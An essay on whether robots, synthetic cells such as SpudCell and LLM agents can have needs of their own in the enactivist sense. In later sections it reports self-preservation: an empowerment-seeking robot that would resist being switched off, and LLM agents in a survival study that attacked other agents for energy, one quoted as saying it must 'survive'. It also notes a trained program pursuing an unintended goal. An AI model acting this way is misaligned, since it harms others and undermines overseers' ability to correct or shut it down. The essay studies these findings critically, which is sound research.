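Froese and Ziemke in effect raise the question about targets for the table robot, and it arises again for the movable set point in a homeostatic robot. Dennett gave a real example, though he used it to make a point about meaning. A vending machine built to accept American quarters will also accept the Panamanian quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984, because American mints struck them from the same stock. If the machine is moved to Panama, the quarter-balboa becomes the right coin and the quarter a fake, although the machine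 works exactly as before.

Animals also have targets that can move. In a fever, the body defends a temperature a degree or two above normal, and the animal usually survives. Asking whether a target can be moved is therefore more useful for telling targets apart than for telling animals from machines. Some targets can move freely, while others can move only so far before something breaks. A robot's battery charge may be a target of the second kind, because a lithium battery is permanently damaged if it runs down too far. So having a target that cannot move freely is not enough to give a machine needs in the enactivists' sense.

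The question about stopping comes from Jonas, amended to allow an organism to pause if it can resume producing itself. The answer is yes for the candle flame, so a yes to this question is not enough either.

Froese and Ziemke point out that a homeostatic device protects the quantities it regulates but leaves its own mechanism exposed. An experimenter could test whether a system maintains its regulator by damaging the regulator slightly and watching whether the rest of the system restores it. Bacteria constantly replace the proteins they use to sense and respond. JCVI-syn3.0, a cell whose designers removed almost every gene they could, still uses 195 of its 473 genes to read the genome and make proteins. These genes let the cell produce its own parts, including the machinery that makes them.

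Engineers can partly imitate self-maintenance. A spacecraft may carry three copies of its control program and rewrite any copy that differs from the other two, so in a limited sense it maintains the program that regulates it. But it maintains only the program's pattern. If the circuits that compare and rewrite the copies wear out, the spacecraft can't make new ones.

| | Could someone change its target without a failure? | Does it cease to exist when it stops? | Does it maintain its regulator? |
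|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that recharges itself | Yes, within the limits of its battery | No | No |
| Candle flame | It has no target | Yes | It has no regulator |
| Dennett's survival machine | Yes, another robot could talk it into a new mission | No, as far as he describes it | He leaves this open |
| JCVI-syn3.0 | No, its metabolism fails without fuel | Yes, apart from pauses such as freezing | Yes |

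None of these answers depends on who made the thing or why. If the answers were the same for an engineered system as for the bacterium, the system would have needs of its own by the standard enactivists apply to cells. Barrett could still ask why failure should count as *bad* for it, but she would have to ask the same about the bacterium.

### A drive that names no goal

If the trouble with designed needs is that somebody chooses the target, an engineer might try a drive that has no particular target. The best-developed candidate is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It measures how much an agent's actions could affect what it senses next. In a state *s*,

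*E*(*s*) = max over *p*(*a*) of [*H*(*S*′) − *H*(*S*′ | *A*)].

Here *A* is the agent's action, *S*′ is its next sensor reading, and *p*(*a*) gives the probability of each action it might take. *H* is entropy, or uncertainty measured in bits, and all the probabilities are those that hold in state *s*. *H*(*S*′) is the uncertainty about the next sensor reading, and *H*(*S*′ | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. The difference is the information that passes from actions to sensors. Empowerment is the largest value this difference can take, which engineers call channel capacity.

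Suppose a robot on a grid can move in four directions and sense its position. On open floor, its four moves lead to four different readings, so its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and leave it where it is, so there are only three possible readings, or about 1.6 bits. A dead end gives 1 bit and a closed box gives 0. If a gale blew the robot to a random square whatever it did, its empowerment would also be 0, because its actions would not affect where it ended up. A robot that maximizes empowerment seeks places where it has many options, but it does not have to use them.

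Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, argue that such a drive meets both of Froese and Ziemke's requirements. They treat zero empowerment as the limit of an agent's viability, because an agent that has lost all influence over what it senses cannot recover without help. Switching off a robot reduces its empowerment to zero even if its battery is full, so a robot that protected its empowerment would resist being switched off. By protecting its empowerment, the robot would also protect its ability to keep doing so. They compare this loop to Maturana and Varela's description of an autopoietic system, which holds its own organization constant, and conclude that the loop amounts to organizational closure.

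For adaptivity, they cite an earlier simulation in which agents that maximized empowerment kept themselves going when energy was scarce, without any explicit definition of death. They also describe an agent crossing a narrow bridge in a wind. The agent is either intact or lost, never partly damaged, but it can still treat the edge of the bridge as worse than the middle, because a gust is more likely to blow it off from there and leave it unable to act.

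They conclude that empowerment is "sufficiently intrinsic" to serve as an enactive agent's value function. They concede that empowerment does not by itself give an agent a precarious existence, that it is not truly emergent, and that their argument assumes something has already drawn a boundary between the agent and the world.

These concessions are more serious than the verdict suggests, because constitutive autonomy consists mostly of a precarious existence and a self-made boundary. An engineer could apply the empowerment formula to any boundary, whether it encloses a robot, its left arm, or the robot together with its charger. That makes the formula convenient, but it doesn't identify which of these, if any, is an individual with something to lose.

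Empowerment also doesn't measure whether the system that seeks it is intact. It depends on what an agent's actions *would* do, not on whether anything in the agent is fit to choose among them. If somebody erased the program that seeks empowerment but left the sensors and motors working, the formula would give the same value. Conversely, a completely paralysed patient on a ventilator has no empowerment, although her metabolism is still repairing her body. Guckelsberger and Salge define death as the inability to recover unaided, which puts this patient in the same class as a robot that someone has switched off. Enactivists would say that this definition omits the difference they care about, which is that the patient's body is still maintaining itself and the robot is not.

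Even with this drive, the designer still chooses the target. Changing one sign in the program would make the robot seek out corners, dead ends and finally its own off switch, without damaging its parts.

### Designing the conditions instead of the agent

A more radical way to remove the designer is Froese and Ziemke's second-order emergence, in which the agent forms itself. They find a precedent in von Uexküll, who contrasted a pocket watch with a newt. A watchmaker makes the hands, springs and wheels and then assembles them, whereas a newt is already a whole as a single cell, before it grows its organs outward.

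JCVI-syn3.0 lies between the two. The researchers assembled its genome much as a watchmaker would, but they needed a living cell to turn the genome into a bacterium. This gives Froese and Ziemke some practical support. When every part of a system needs the others to be working already, it is hard to find an order in which to assemble them, and letting the system grow may be the only feasible method.

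It does not follow that a system must form without direct help for its needs to be its own. When someone pulls a bath plug, a whirlpool can form without anyone assembling it, yet it needs nothing. The line between direct and indirect influence is also hard to draw. An engineer might fill a thousand tanks with chemicals, wait for droplets to form, and keep only the tanks where the droplets absorb spilled oil. The engineer would not have shaped any of the droplets, but would have selected among them as a breeder selects among hens.

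Froese and Ziemke also acknowledge that an engineer who created an autonomous system might not be able to recognize it. A membrane shows where to look for a self-producing chemical system, but a pattern of movement may have no visible boundary, and it is unclear what should count as a process in it. Someone could create an autonomous system without noticing if, as Froese and Ziemke think possible, one can form in the interaction between several ordinary robots, none of which is autonomous by itself.

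Guckelsberger and Salge suggest using empowerment to guide the choice of which environments to prepare. The engineer would look for conditions in which processes behave as if they were increasing an agent's empowerment, without deciding which variables the agent should regulate. This leaves more open than a list of set points does. But the engineer has still decided what sort of agent counts as a success, so the designer's influence remains in a more general form.

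### Whether an algorithm can set its own goals

The biologist Johannes Jaeger argued in 2023 that no such method will work as long as the resulting system is an algorithm. He contrasts algorithms with organisms in three ways. Organisms manufacture themselves and can therefore set their own goals, while an algorithm pursues a target supplied from outside. In an organism the symbolic and the physical are inseparable, while engineers design computers to keep software as independent of hardware as possible. Organisms also have to work out what is relevant in a world where most problems are poorly defined, while an algorithm starts from a problem someone has already defined. Jaeger concludes that artificial agents only mimic agency.

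The contrast describes most software well, but it does not by itself show that algorithms could *never* set goals. Trained programs sometimes pursue targets that nobody gave them. In an experiment published in 2022, researchers trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end. This counts against the premise that an algorithm's target always comes from outside, but it does little to show that the program has a goal of its own. Further training could make the program seek the coin without anything in it failing, so by the question about targets, its accidental goal is no more its own than the intended one.

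A better reply is that an algorithm could control a robot that makes its own motors and processors. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out in principle how a machine could read a description of itself, build a copy from parts and then copy the description too. A similar machine might keep replacing its own controller. Jaeger could say that the agent would then be the whole machine and not the algorithm. That seems right, but it would mean that a machine run by an algorithm could be an agent. Organisms do not fit his contrast perfectly either. The genome of JCVI-syn3.0 existed as a computer file before anyone made the molecule, although it could function only inside a closely related cell.

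Jaeger also draws on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who held that an organism makes all the parts that do the making inside it. Rosen thought that this circularity made a complete computer model of an organism impossible. In 2009 Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart answered by expressing the circularity in the lambda calculus, a formal language that can express anything a computer can calculate and in which functions can operate on themselves. Some of Rosen's followers deny that this captures what he meant. If it does, circular organization alone does not rule out a computer model. But a formal description does not produce physical parts, so Jaeger can still insist that a system with goals of its own must physically make its parts. A robot controlled by an algorithm might do that.

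## Robots and synthetic cells that feed, repair or build themselves

Engineers have built robots that run on food and robots that replace parts of their own bodies, and chemists have made vesicles (tiny fluid-filled sacs) that renew their own membranes. No robot yet makes its own motors and processors. How close each of these systems comes to producing itself depends on what it renews and what people still have to supply.

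### A robot that runs on flies

EcoBot-II, a robot built in Bristol, England, got its electricity from bacteria. *Energetically autonomous robots* (Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues, 2006) describes eight microbial fuel cells set around the rim of the robot, which was 27 centimetres across. Each cell held bacteria from sewage sludge and, in the longest runs, one dead fly. The bacteria release electrons as they digest food. These electrons reach an electrode and flow through a circuit to a second electrode, where they combine with oxygen from the air and hydrogen ions to form water.

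The current was too weak to drive the motors continuously, so the robot stored charge in capacitors. When the charge reached an upper threshold, the robot used it to move toward a light, measure the temperature and send the reading by radio. It then stood still until the capacitors filled again. It repeated this cycle about every 14 minutes for up to 12 days.

Earlier robots of this kind ran on refined sugar and on added chemicals that they could not replace from their surroundings. EcoBot-II used raw food and air, but researchers still had to put the flies in, moisten the electrodes with artificial seawater every morning, and top up the fuel cells with rainwater. The robot could not catch food or remove its own waste. Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues, in *EcoBot-III*, call its successor a robot with guts. It was meant to collect its own food and water.

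Over 12 days, EcoBot-II must have stopped and restarted about 1,200 times. Stopping did not harm its motors or circuits. Its bacteria kept digesting during the stops, and would eventually have died without food. Only the bacteria therefore depended on their own activity to continue existing, and they were already alive when the engineers installed them.

Froese and Ziemke concede that EcoBot-II is slightly more precarious than a robot that recharges at a socket, because its microbes can die. But they hold that EcoBot-II's need for a steady energy supply is still imposed from outside, whereas an organism's own activity creates the conditions it has to meet. They accept the description of the robot by its makers, Ieropoulos, Melhuish and colleagues, as a partner in a symbiosis, which the makers called primitive in *EcoBot-II*.

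If a later robot found all its own food, its foraging would keep the microbes alive and the microbes would power its foraging, so each would stop without the other. Froese and Ziemke propose that the autonomous individual would then be this loop of activity, which runs through the robot and its surroundings, rather than the robot itself. Engineers could tighten the loop by letting the microbes' condition and the robot's controller influence each other.

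EcoBot-II does not have such a loop, because people brought the flies. If the microbes died in a robot that did have one, recharging its capacitors would restart the wheels but not the digestion, and somebody would have to add living sludge. The loop would renew only the robot's fuel and bacteria, so the wheels, sensors and electrodes it depended on would still wear out, however well the robot fed itself.

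### Robots that take in parts

Organisms take in material as well as energy, and build it into their bodies. Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Metabolism*, a preprint of work that *Science Advances* published in 2025, set out to give robots something similar. They require a robot with a metabolism to meet two conditions:

- It grows without active physical help from anything except other robots made of the same components.
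- It receives nothing from outside but energy and material, and the material comes as robots or robot parts.

The robots are built from motorized bars called Truss Links. Each link is 28 centimetres long, weighs 280 grams and can extend to 43 centimetres. A magnet at each end lets it attach to other links from many angles, and it detaches by pulling the magnets back inside.

A single link can only crawl forwards and backwards. In the main experiment, six links formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which joined to make a flat shape like a diamond with a tail. This shape crawled off a ledge and folded up against an obstacle into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which let it move down a slope about two-thirds faster.

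The links could also recover from some damage. Several structures broke apart when they crawled off a 30-centimetre ledge. Some reassembled, but others lost links that rolled away. In another test, a tetrahedron dropped a walking stick that was treated as having a dead battery, and picked up a replacement. Another tetrahedron reached down through a slot and lifted a group of flat links so that they could form a tetrahedron too. This last experiment worked in three of ten attempts once Wyder and colleagues had settled on a layout.

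A person controlled all of this from a keyboard, either command by command or by starting a prewritten routine. The operator also had to learn how to do this. Wyder and colleagues needed 37 attempts to form the first tetrahedron, adjusting the obstacle and the carpet along the way, and succeeded on the sixth try after the last adjustment. Their first condition rules out physical help but allows someone else to make the decisions, so a robot can satisfy it without regulating anything. Here the regulator was the human operator, whom the robot does not maintain.

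Wyder and colleagues also tested what the links would form by chance, using 2,000 simulations of 20 minutes each with random starting positions and commands. The diamond with a tail appeared in 44.3 per cent of the runs, but a tetrahedron never formed. They conclude that more runs would have produced one, and that links could grow even by acting at random. This is probably right in principle, because an operator had already found commands that worked. But the simulations added up to nearly 28 days, and real links would have run out of charge long before then.

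The researchers also made the links, from standard components that cost more than $200 per link. *Self-Concern Across Scales* (2022) distinguishes between machines that assemble copies of themselves out of supplied parts and machines that continually synthesize their own parts. A tetrahedron of Truss Links arranges parts that people have manufactured, and does neither of these things by itself.

Wyder and colleagues compare Truss Links to the 20 or so amino acids from which organisms build proteins. People cannot make nine of those amino acids and have to eat them, so taking in finished components does not disqualify a system from having a metabolism. But an amino acid does very little alone, and a cell has to join hundreds in the right order to make one working enzyme. A Truss Link arrives with its motors, battery and circuits already working, so adding one to a robot is more like transplanting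 an organ than eating.

Wyder and colleagues programmed each of the robot's links to contract and release its magnets when its battery runs low. If every battery ran down, the tetrahedron would fall apart, whereas an ordinary robot would stay in one piece. Because of this rule, the tetrahedron seems to meet Jonas's test, taken literally, of existing only while it has power. The magnets are permanent and hold without electricity, so without the rule the tetrahedron could sit intact on a shelf for years. The links also survive the collapse unharmed. The tetrahedron's precariousness is therefore programmed in, like that of a simulated cell that a line of code deletes when its energy falls below 20.

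### Vesicles that make their own membranes

Chemists start with much less than a robot, but the parts they work with can at least take part in their own production. The vesicles that led Thompson to separate autopoiesis from life came from Luisi's laboratory in Zurich. In one experiment, which Zepik, Blöchliger and Luisi (2001), in *A Chemical Model of Homeostasis*, reported, two reactions competed over a membrane made of oleate, a form of the main fatty acid in olive oil:

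1. The chemists added an oily substance called oleic anhydride. At the membrane it reacted with water and split into new oleate, which joined the membrane.
2. They also added osmium tetroxide, which attacked the oleate and turned it into a substance that does not form such membranes.

The vesicles grew and could multiply when membrane molecules were produced faster than they were destroyed, and collapsed when destruction was faster. When the two rates matched, the amount of membrane stayed the same while its molecules were constantly replaced, as in a cell that is neither growing nor dying. The membrane also catalyzes the reaction that supplies its molecules.

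A vesicle can keep a steady amount of membrane without anything in it correcting departures from that amount, although the word "homeostasis" suggests such a correction. A simple calculation, which does not model the experiment itself, shows why. Suppose that each minute a vesicle gains 5 units of membrane and loses 5 per cent of what it has. It settles at 100 units, where the gain and the loss are equal. If an accident reduces it to 60, it loses only 3 units a minute and grows back. But if a chemist adds more oxidizer and the loss rate doubles to 10 per cent, it settles at 50 units, and nothing in it acts to make up the difference. The vesicle is self-producing on the minimal definition, but it has no adaptivity in Di Paolo's sense.

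One reason to doubt that the vesicle has needs like a cell's is that its network is so small. The network makes one kind of part by one reaction, and the vesicle has no separate structures that could do different jobs for it. The fact that the chemists supplied the poison as well as the food is a weaker reason, because oxygen from the atmosphere damages the membranes of living cells, and we still regard the need for repair as the cells' own.

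Other chemists have built systems that regulate themselves without producing their own parts. *A synthetic metabolic network for physicochemical homeostasis* describes vesicles with a pathway that produces ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. The pathway kept the level of ATP constant when demand for it changed, whereas Zepik and colleagues' vesicles could not regulate their membranes in this way. But the pathway does not produce the proteins it consists of, so the regulation would end once those proteins failed.

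### A cell assembled from a list of ingredients

Biologists who want to build a cell from nonliving parts usually give a vesicle some DNA and the machinery to read it, because a cell makes its proteins by reading its genes. By 2025, researchers had made vesicles that carried genes for six proteins, copied their own DNA and produced some of their own membrane material. Getting such a vesicle to divide was harder, because a living cell divides with the help of an internal skeleton of protein fibres.

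In July 2026, Kate Adamala, Aaron Engelhart and their colleagues at the University of Minnesota announced a synthetic cell, called SpudCell, that feeds, grows, copies its DNA and divides. The university's *World’s first synthetic cell with a complete life cycle* (2026) describes it as built entirely from nonliving components, although some, including the ribosomes that make its proteins, came from bacteria. Other scientists had not yet reviewed the results when the team released them.

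SpudCell combines functions that laboratories had mostly produced separately. Science News' *No, SpudCells aren’t alive* reports that other groups had made membranes that divide and had copied DNA inside artificial cells, but nobody had linked the two so that the DNA controlled growth and division. According to Lab Manager's *Synthetic Cell System Integrates Growth, Genome Replication, and Division*, SpudCell's genome has about 90,000 base pairs, the units of the genetic code, spread over seven pieces of DNA.

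Much of the synthetic cell's life cycle depends on alpha-hemolysin, a membrane protein that the cell makes from its own genes. With a chemical tag attached, the protein draws in small "feeder" vesicles, which fuse with the cell and empty their contents into it. It also holds another protein, streptavidin, on the outside of the membrane. As more streptavidin collects there, the crowding bends the membrane until a piece buds off. This process makes up for the cell's lack of a skeleton, though Adamala says it wastes time and energy.

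| Function | What SpudCell's own genes contribute | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding and growing | The protein that attracts feeder vesicles | The feeders, with their lipids and other contents |
| Copying DNA | Replication machinery | The raw materials |
| Making proteins | Part of the machinery | Ribosomes, transfer RNA and enzymes |
| Dividing | The protein that anchors the crowding molecules | Streptavidin and a linking molecule |
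| Processing food for energy | Nothing | Sugar and enzymes |
| Making ribosomes | Nothing | Ribosomes from *E. coli* |

Quanta Magazine's *For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides* adds that SpudCell has no defences and no good way to remove waste, and concludes that it is not alive by any definition. Adamala told Live Science that she does not believe it is alive either (*Scientists just created the most lifelike cell ever made in a lab*).

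SpudCell's most important limitation in self-production is that it can use ribosomes but cannot make them. Ribosomes consist largely of proteins and RNA, and in a living cell they make the proteins that go into new ribosomes. JCVI-syn3.0, the bacterium with a minimal genome, still devotes much of that genome to this kind of work. Similarly to SpudCell, the 1974 automaton repaired its membrane with a catalyst it never had to produce. Jack Szostak, who studies the origin of life and once supervised Adamala's doctorate, told Quanta Magazine that a version able to make its own ribosomes and other machinery would be much closer to a bacterium.

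SpudCells also falter after about five rounds of division. Scientific American's *Did scientists just create synthetic life?* reports two possible causes. The ribosomes may deteriorate or become too thinly spread as the cells divide, and daughter cells do not always inherit every piece of DNA. After five rounds, only about 30 per cent of the cells have the whole genome. If the rate of loss were constant, about 79 per cent would keep the whole genome in each round, and only 9 per cent would still have it after ten rounds. People can keep individual cells supplied by adding feeders, but this cannot restore a missing gene.

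SpudCell really declines, and no programmer chose the point at which it fails, so it is a better example of precariousness than the tetrahedron that drops apart on command. But much of what keeps it going happens outside it. It doesn't make the feeders, which carry many of the parts that a bacterium would produce for itself.

### Whether anyone has built a Type IIc system

In 2009, Froese and Ziemke wrote that nobody had artificially created a Type IIc system, their label for one that produces itself and regulates its own interactions. They explained that such a system would have to produce its sensors, its effectors and the mechanism connecting them through the same activity that keeps it in existence. Researchers have since made artificial cells that detect chemical signals from bacteria and send signals back, but these cells did not make themselves.

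SpudCell is the strongest candidate among systems built from nonliving parts, because it makes the protein it feeds through. SynBioBeta's *The Cell Built from Scratch That Will Change How Biology Is Engineered* describes an experiment that might look like regulation. The team gave some cells a mutation that increased production of alpha-hemolysin, then made them compete with ordinary cells for a reduced supply of feeders. The mutated cells fed and grew faster, divided more, and outcompeted the others within five generations.

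This shows that SpudCell's genes affect how much it takes in, but not that a cell takes in more *when it is short of something*. The researchers had raised the production of alpha-hemolysin in advance, and the population changed because one type left more descendants, not because any cell responded to a shortage. A SpudCell would probably feed more slowly as its supplies ran down, because it would make less protein, including less of the protein that attracts feeders. Egbert and Barandiaran's simulated habits have the same weakness.

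An experimenter could check this by cutting the supply of feeders and measuring how much alpha-hemolysin each cell then made. Engineers could probably add a genetic switch that raised production when feeders ran low. SpudCell would then be adaptive, because it would regulate its feeding, but it still could not make its own ribosomes and so would not fully produce itself.

Chemists who want to build robots out of molecules also describe the combination as something for the future. The 2023 review *Tracing a new path in the field of AI and robotics* describes its "ultimate and ambitious goal" as a membrane-bound assembly that can sense, decide and act, powered by a metabolic unit. This goal is a little easier than Type IIc, because the review lists the modules a chemical robot should have but does not require the robot to make them.

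On the published evidence, Froese and Ziemke's statement still seems to hold for systems built from nonliving parts, although there may be a less well-known claim to the contrary. It is less secure if a builder may start with a cell. In March 2026, biologists reported that they had killed bacteria with a drug that disabled their genomes, then revived some of them by transplanting a synthetic genome. Strictly speaking, those cells came from nonliving parts too, but the parts included a complete membrane and working ribosomes, all in the right places, which an earlier bacterium had made. If a bacterium revived in this way could also sense its own condition and change its behaviour to improve it, it would do everything that Type IIc requires, but it would still be an open question whether it was artificially generated in Froese and Ziemke's sense.

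## Language-model agents that must pay to keep running

A language-model agent makes none of the hardware it runs on, whereas SpudCell makes some of its own parts, but the agent can do much more, such as write software or run a website. The agent consists of a language model and a program that starts the model, feeds its earlier output back to it and lets it use tools such as a web browser. Running it costs money because everything the model reads or writes takes computing time on somebody's machine.

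Some researchers have turned this cost into something like hunger. In *The Energy Society* (2026), agents in a simulated community use energy whenever they generate text, and larger models use it faster. An agent regains energy by completing jobs or receiving donations, and shuts down when it runs out. The paper uses "survival" only as an analogy. Other researchers, drawing openly on enactive ideas, have charged agents real money or made an agent's simulated death permanent.

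### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, judge language models by three conditions that Barandiaran and two colleagues had proposed in 2009:

- **Individuality.** The system produces or at least sustains itself, and so sets itself apart from its surroundings.
- **Normativity.** This process gives the system norms, because some conditions would bring it to an end.
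- **Interactional asymmetry.** The system is the source of its dealings with its surroundings and regulates them by its own norms.

A hospital patient shows why the last condition is separate. A nurse may do exactly what the patient needs, but the nurse is the one acting.

In Barandiaran and Almendros's view, language models fail the condition of individuality because they depend on people to exist and because it is hard to say what the individual would be. It might be the text passing through the network, the network's fixed operations, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it computes. An ordinary conversation also does not change the model's weights (the numbers set by training).

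On normativity, Barandiaran and Almendros point out that developers choose the measure of error that training reduces. They add that a model can often find the mistakes in its answer when a user asks, but otherwise carries on without noticing them. This second observation is weaker evidence than it was because, as they acknowledge, developers now train models to check their own reasoning. It also matters less than the first, since a model that caught every mistake would still lose nothing by making one.

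Whether language-model agents meet the condition of asymmetry is less clear. A bare model only responds to prompts, but an agent with a memory, plans and tools writes much of the text that guides its next actions. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a language model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to know what he is doing. They grant that a well-designed agent program makes a model partly more than reactive. They still classify the model as an automaton, a "library-that-talks", because it has no individuality or norms of its own.

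However, they do not insist on metabolism, and accept that a network of habits could also make a system an individual. A budget might therefore help either by giving the agent something to lose or by forcing it into self-sustaining patterns of activity.

### What a speaker has to lose

Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, reach a similar verdict by looking at conversation. They adopt an enactive account of language, in which people speak to manage tensions between them and each remark leaves new tensions behind. An apology, for example, may calm an argument but leave open who pays for the damage. Speaking in this sense requires a body, participation with others and precariousness. Birhane and McGann think language models have none of these, and that nothing is at risk for ChatGPT when it produces text.

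They distinguish precariousness in the enactivists' technical sense from *precarity*, a person's exposure to injustice, exploitation or injury from taking part in social life. For example, an employee who criticizes her manager risks losing her job, but this does not immediately threaten her metabolism.

Birhane and McGann's main example is "algospeak", the substitute words people use to get past automatic filters on social media. For instance, users write "unalive" for "dead" so they can keep talking about death on a platform that suppresses the word. Birhane and McGann doubt that a language model would invent such words without prompting, because it is under no pressure to keep a conversation going. They argue that if such pressure were possible, models would already be steering conversations toward what the models "want" to talk about.

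Critics and defenders can both look for this, but Birhane and McGann also say that fluent text could never be enough evidence. The evidence would have to come from embodied interaction in which something matters to the participants. Otherwise a model could pass the test by imitating people who have something to lose.

### Two agents and nothing to eat

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put eight language models into a simulated world to see whether they would try to survive without being told to. The world was a 30-by-30 grid with scattered energy sources. An agent used one unit of energy per step to stay still, two to move and 150 to reproduce. An agent whose energy reached zero died, and the program removed it. Each agent could see the area around it, send messages, give energy away, or kill another agent and take its energy.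 The prompt described the surroundings and the available actions but set no goal.

When energy was plentiful, agents reproduced and the population grew exponentially. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that this reflects an intrinsic drive to reproduce. But they had listed reproduction among a handful of available actions, and an agent with plenty of energy and no goal might well try any of them. They also ran this experiment with only one model, GPT-4o-mini, to save money.

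In the harsher scarcity experiment, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and nothing to collect. In a separate test, Masumori and Ikegami told an agent to fetch treasure, and the path to it crossed lethal poison.

| Model | Attacked when energy was scarce | Shared when energy was scarce | Attacked when the prompt mentioned a game | Went for the treasure through poison |
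|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 83% |

Some of the agents explained their actions, including one that sent its victim the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." When the route to the treasure was safe, every model except GPT-4o-mini complied every time, so the poison clearly changed how several of them behaved.

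The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, and the reported spreads also fit six trials per model. GPT-4o's rate of 83 per cent would then be five attacks in six trials. The results don't look like a single drive that some models have and others lack. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed for energy in half its trials but always walked into the poison when told to. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and usually gave its energy away, yet it mostly refused to walk into the poison.

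The most informative result concerns the word "game". When Masumori and Ikegami described the situation as a game, GPT-4o attacked in one of six trials instead of five, although the energy rules were the same. With so few trials this is only suggestive, since chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 8 per cent of the time. If the effect is real, GPT-4o's behaviour depended on how the situation was described as well as on what would happen to it. A person might also relax on hearing that something is a game, but they would be relying on the word to mean that nobody will really die, whereas here the agent died under the same conditions as before.

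### Six agents on a budget

Masumori and Ikegami later joined colleagues in a project that replaced simulated energy with money. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents that had run on the open internet for about twelve weeks by mid-June 2026 and were still running when the paper was written. Two agents used a Claude model, two used Gemini, one used GPT and one used a Gemma model on a local machine. Every call to the model reduced the agent's budget, and an empty budget counted as death.

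The models themselves kept no memory between sessions, so each agent had a store of memories, as well as text files in which it described who it was and how it meant to act. The program gave the agent these files at the start of each session. Because the agent could rewrite them, each session helped shape the next.

Early on, the program woke the first agent every five minutes. Overnight, it woke dozens of times at a few cents each, and most of the day's budget went on waking up only to go back to sleep, so the researchers lengthened the interval. The agent then chose the name sami and rewrote its file around the message "To the next self who wakes up: good morning. Start reading here." The hero of *Memento* also leaves himself notes, but he has a living body that would need food even if he lost them all.

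The agents were supposed to earn enough to cover their running costs, but none did before their fixed starting balance of 600 dollars ran out. From 9 May the researchers gave them an allowance of 15 dollars a day. Around day 79, sami published a collection of its own essays, and on day 85 a stranger bought a copy for 5 dollars, a third of one day's allowance. This was the first money an agent had earned outside the tasks the researchers set.

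Masumori and colleagues give two reasons for the shortfall. Agents can't use most ways of earning money online, because websites are designed for a human who can verify a phone number and solve a puzzle. The agents were also poor at finding work for themselves. They solved assigned problems competently but were much worse at identifying which problems they needed to solve to keep running. Bacteria reliably find what they need to live, even though they can't do work that people would pay for.

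The agents did become more active on their own. Masumori and colleagues counted an agent's message on the chat platform Discord as spontaneous if nobody had written to the agent in the previous 15 minutes, and the share of such messages rose until it dominated. This looks like the pressure to speak that Birhane and McGann said was missing, but spontaneous activity climbed steeply after the researchers changed the agents' instructions in late April. The agent platform's original system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives first) described the agents as assistants with no goals of their own and barred them from pursuing self-preservation. The researchers deleted this, told the agents that they were "artificial life, living in the real world", and changed the labels in their transcripts from "Assistant" and "User" to "Self" and "Other".

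Masumori and colleagues say plainly that they cannot separate what emerged from what this rewriting produced. They admit other complications too:

- They kept adding processes, sensors and tools during the run, often because an agent had asked for them.
- People created accounts for the agents and repaired failures.
- The agents could find out that they were part of an artificial-life experiment, and the subject came up in their conversations.

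Masumori and colleagues regard these departures from a controlled experiment as part of their method, because they wanted to learn what such an agent would need. That is reasonable for an exploratory project, but nobody can tell from OpenLife whether a budget by itself makes an agent act for its own survival. Testing that would require running the same agents with the same prompt and no budget.

The project also measured individuation by testing how easily a program could use the content the agents produced on their own to tell them apart. The differences grew from almost nothing in early April to a peak in mid-May, then settled well above their starting level. In conversation, the agents remained nearly indistinguishable. Individuality in Barandiaran and Almendros's sense, though, has little to do with being distinctive. It depends on self-maintenance, which is why two identical bacteria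 count as separate individuals and novels don't count as individuals at all, however much they differ.

Masumori and colleagues describe parts of their design as steps toward operational closure but write, "we claim neither closure nor autopoiesis". Their results support this caution, because the agents' activity did not pay for their computing, and the loop that was supposed to sustain them depended on the researchers' money.

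### An agent whose health only falls

Chen and Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, took a more controlled approach. They turned Birhane and McGann's three requirements into conditions that an engineer can check:

- For embodiment, a system needs a continuing state that limits what it can do and bears the consequences. A simulated body is acceptable.
- For participation, the system and a partner must each change what the other does later, through language or other signs.
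- For precariousness, the system's capacity to continue must be able to fail, must depend partly on what it does, and must affect how it behaves.

They then built what they call an Embodied Mortal Agent to meet all three. It is much simpler than the OpenLife agents. A learning program chooses among four actions, and a fixed routine supplies the words. The agent starts with 350 units of health, which can fall but never rise. In each encounter a partner asks for something, and the agent can refuse silently, refuse and appeal for protection, answer and appeal, or answer and propose an exchange. The partner then either protects the agent from that round's wear or lets it happen.

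An unprotected round takes about 4 units from an agent at full health. An appeal takes 0.25 and an answer with either kind of request takes 1.75, whether or not the partner responds. By a rough calculation, appealing is worthwhile if the chance of protection is better than one in sixteen (0.25/4), and answering is worth the extra 1.5 units only if it raises that chance by more than 37.5 percentage points (1.5/4). All these losses grow as the agent's health declines and have nearly doubled by the end. An agent that always stayed silent would last roughly 60 encounters.

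Chen and Chen based the agent's reward on homeostatic reinforcement learning, but replaced the usual set point with expected remaining life. The agent learned which partners responded to which approach. Some populations of partners rewarded appeals after polite requests and exchanges after businesslike ones, while others did the reverse. Agents placed in these different populations learned opposite habits of speech. Agents that used what they had learned about particular partners and styles of request lived 5 to 6 per cent longer than agents that ignored these differences.

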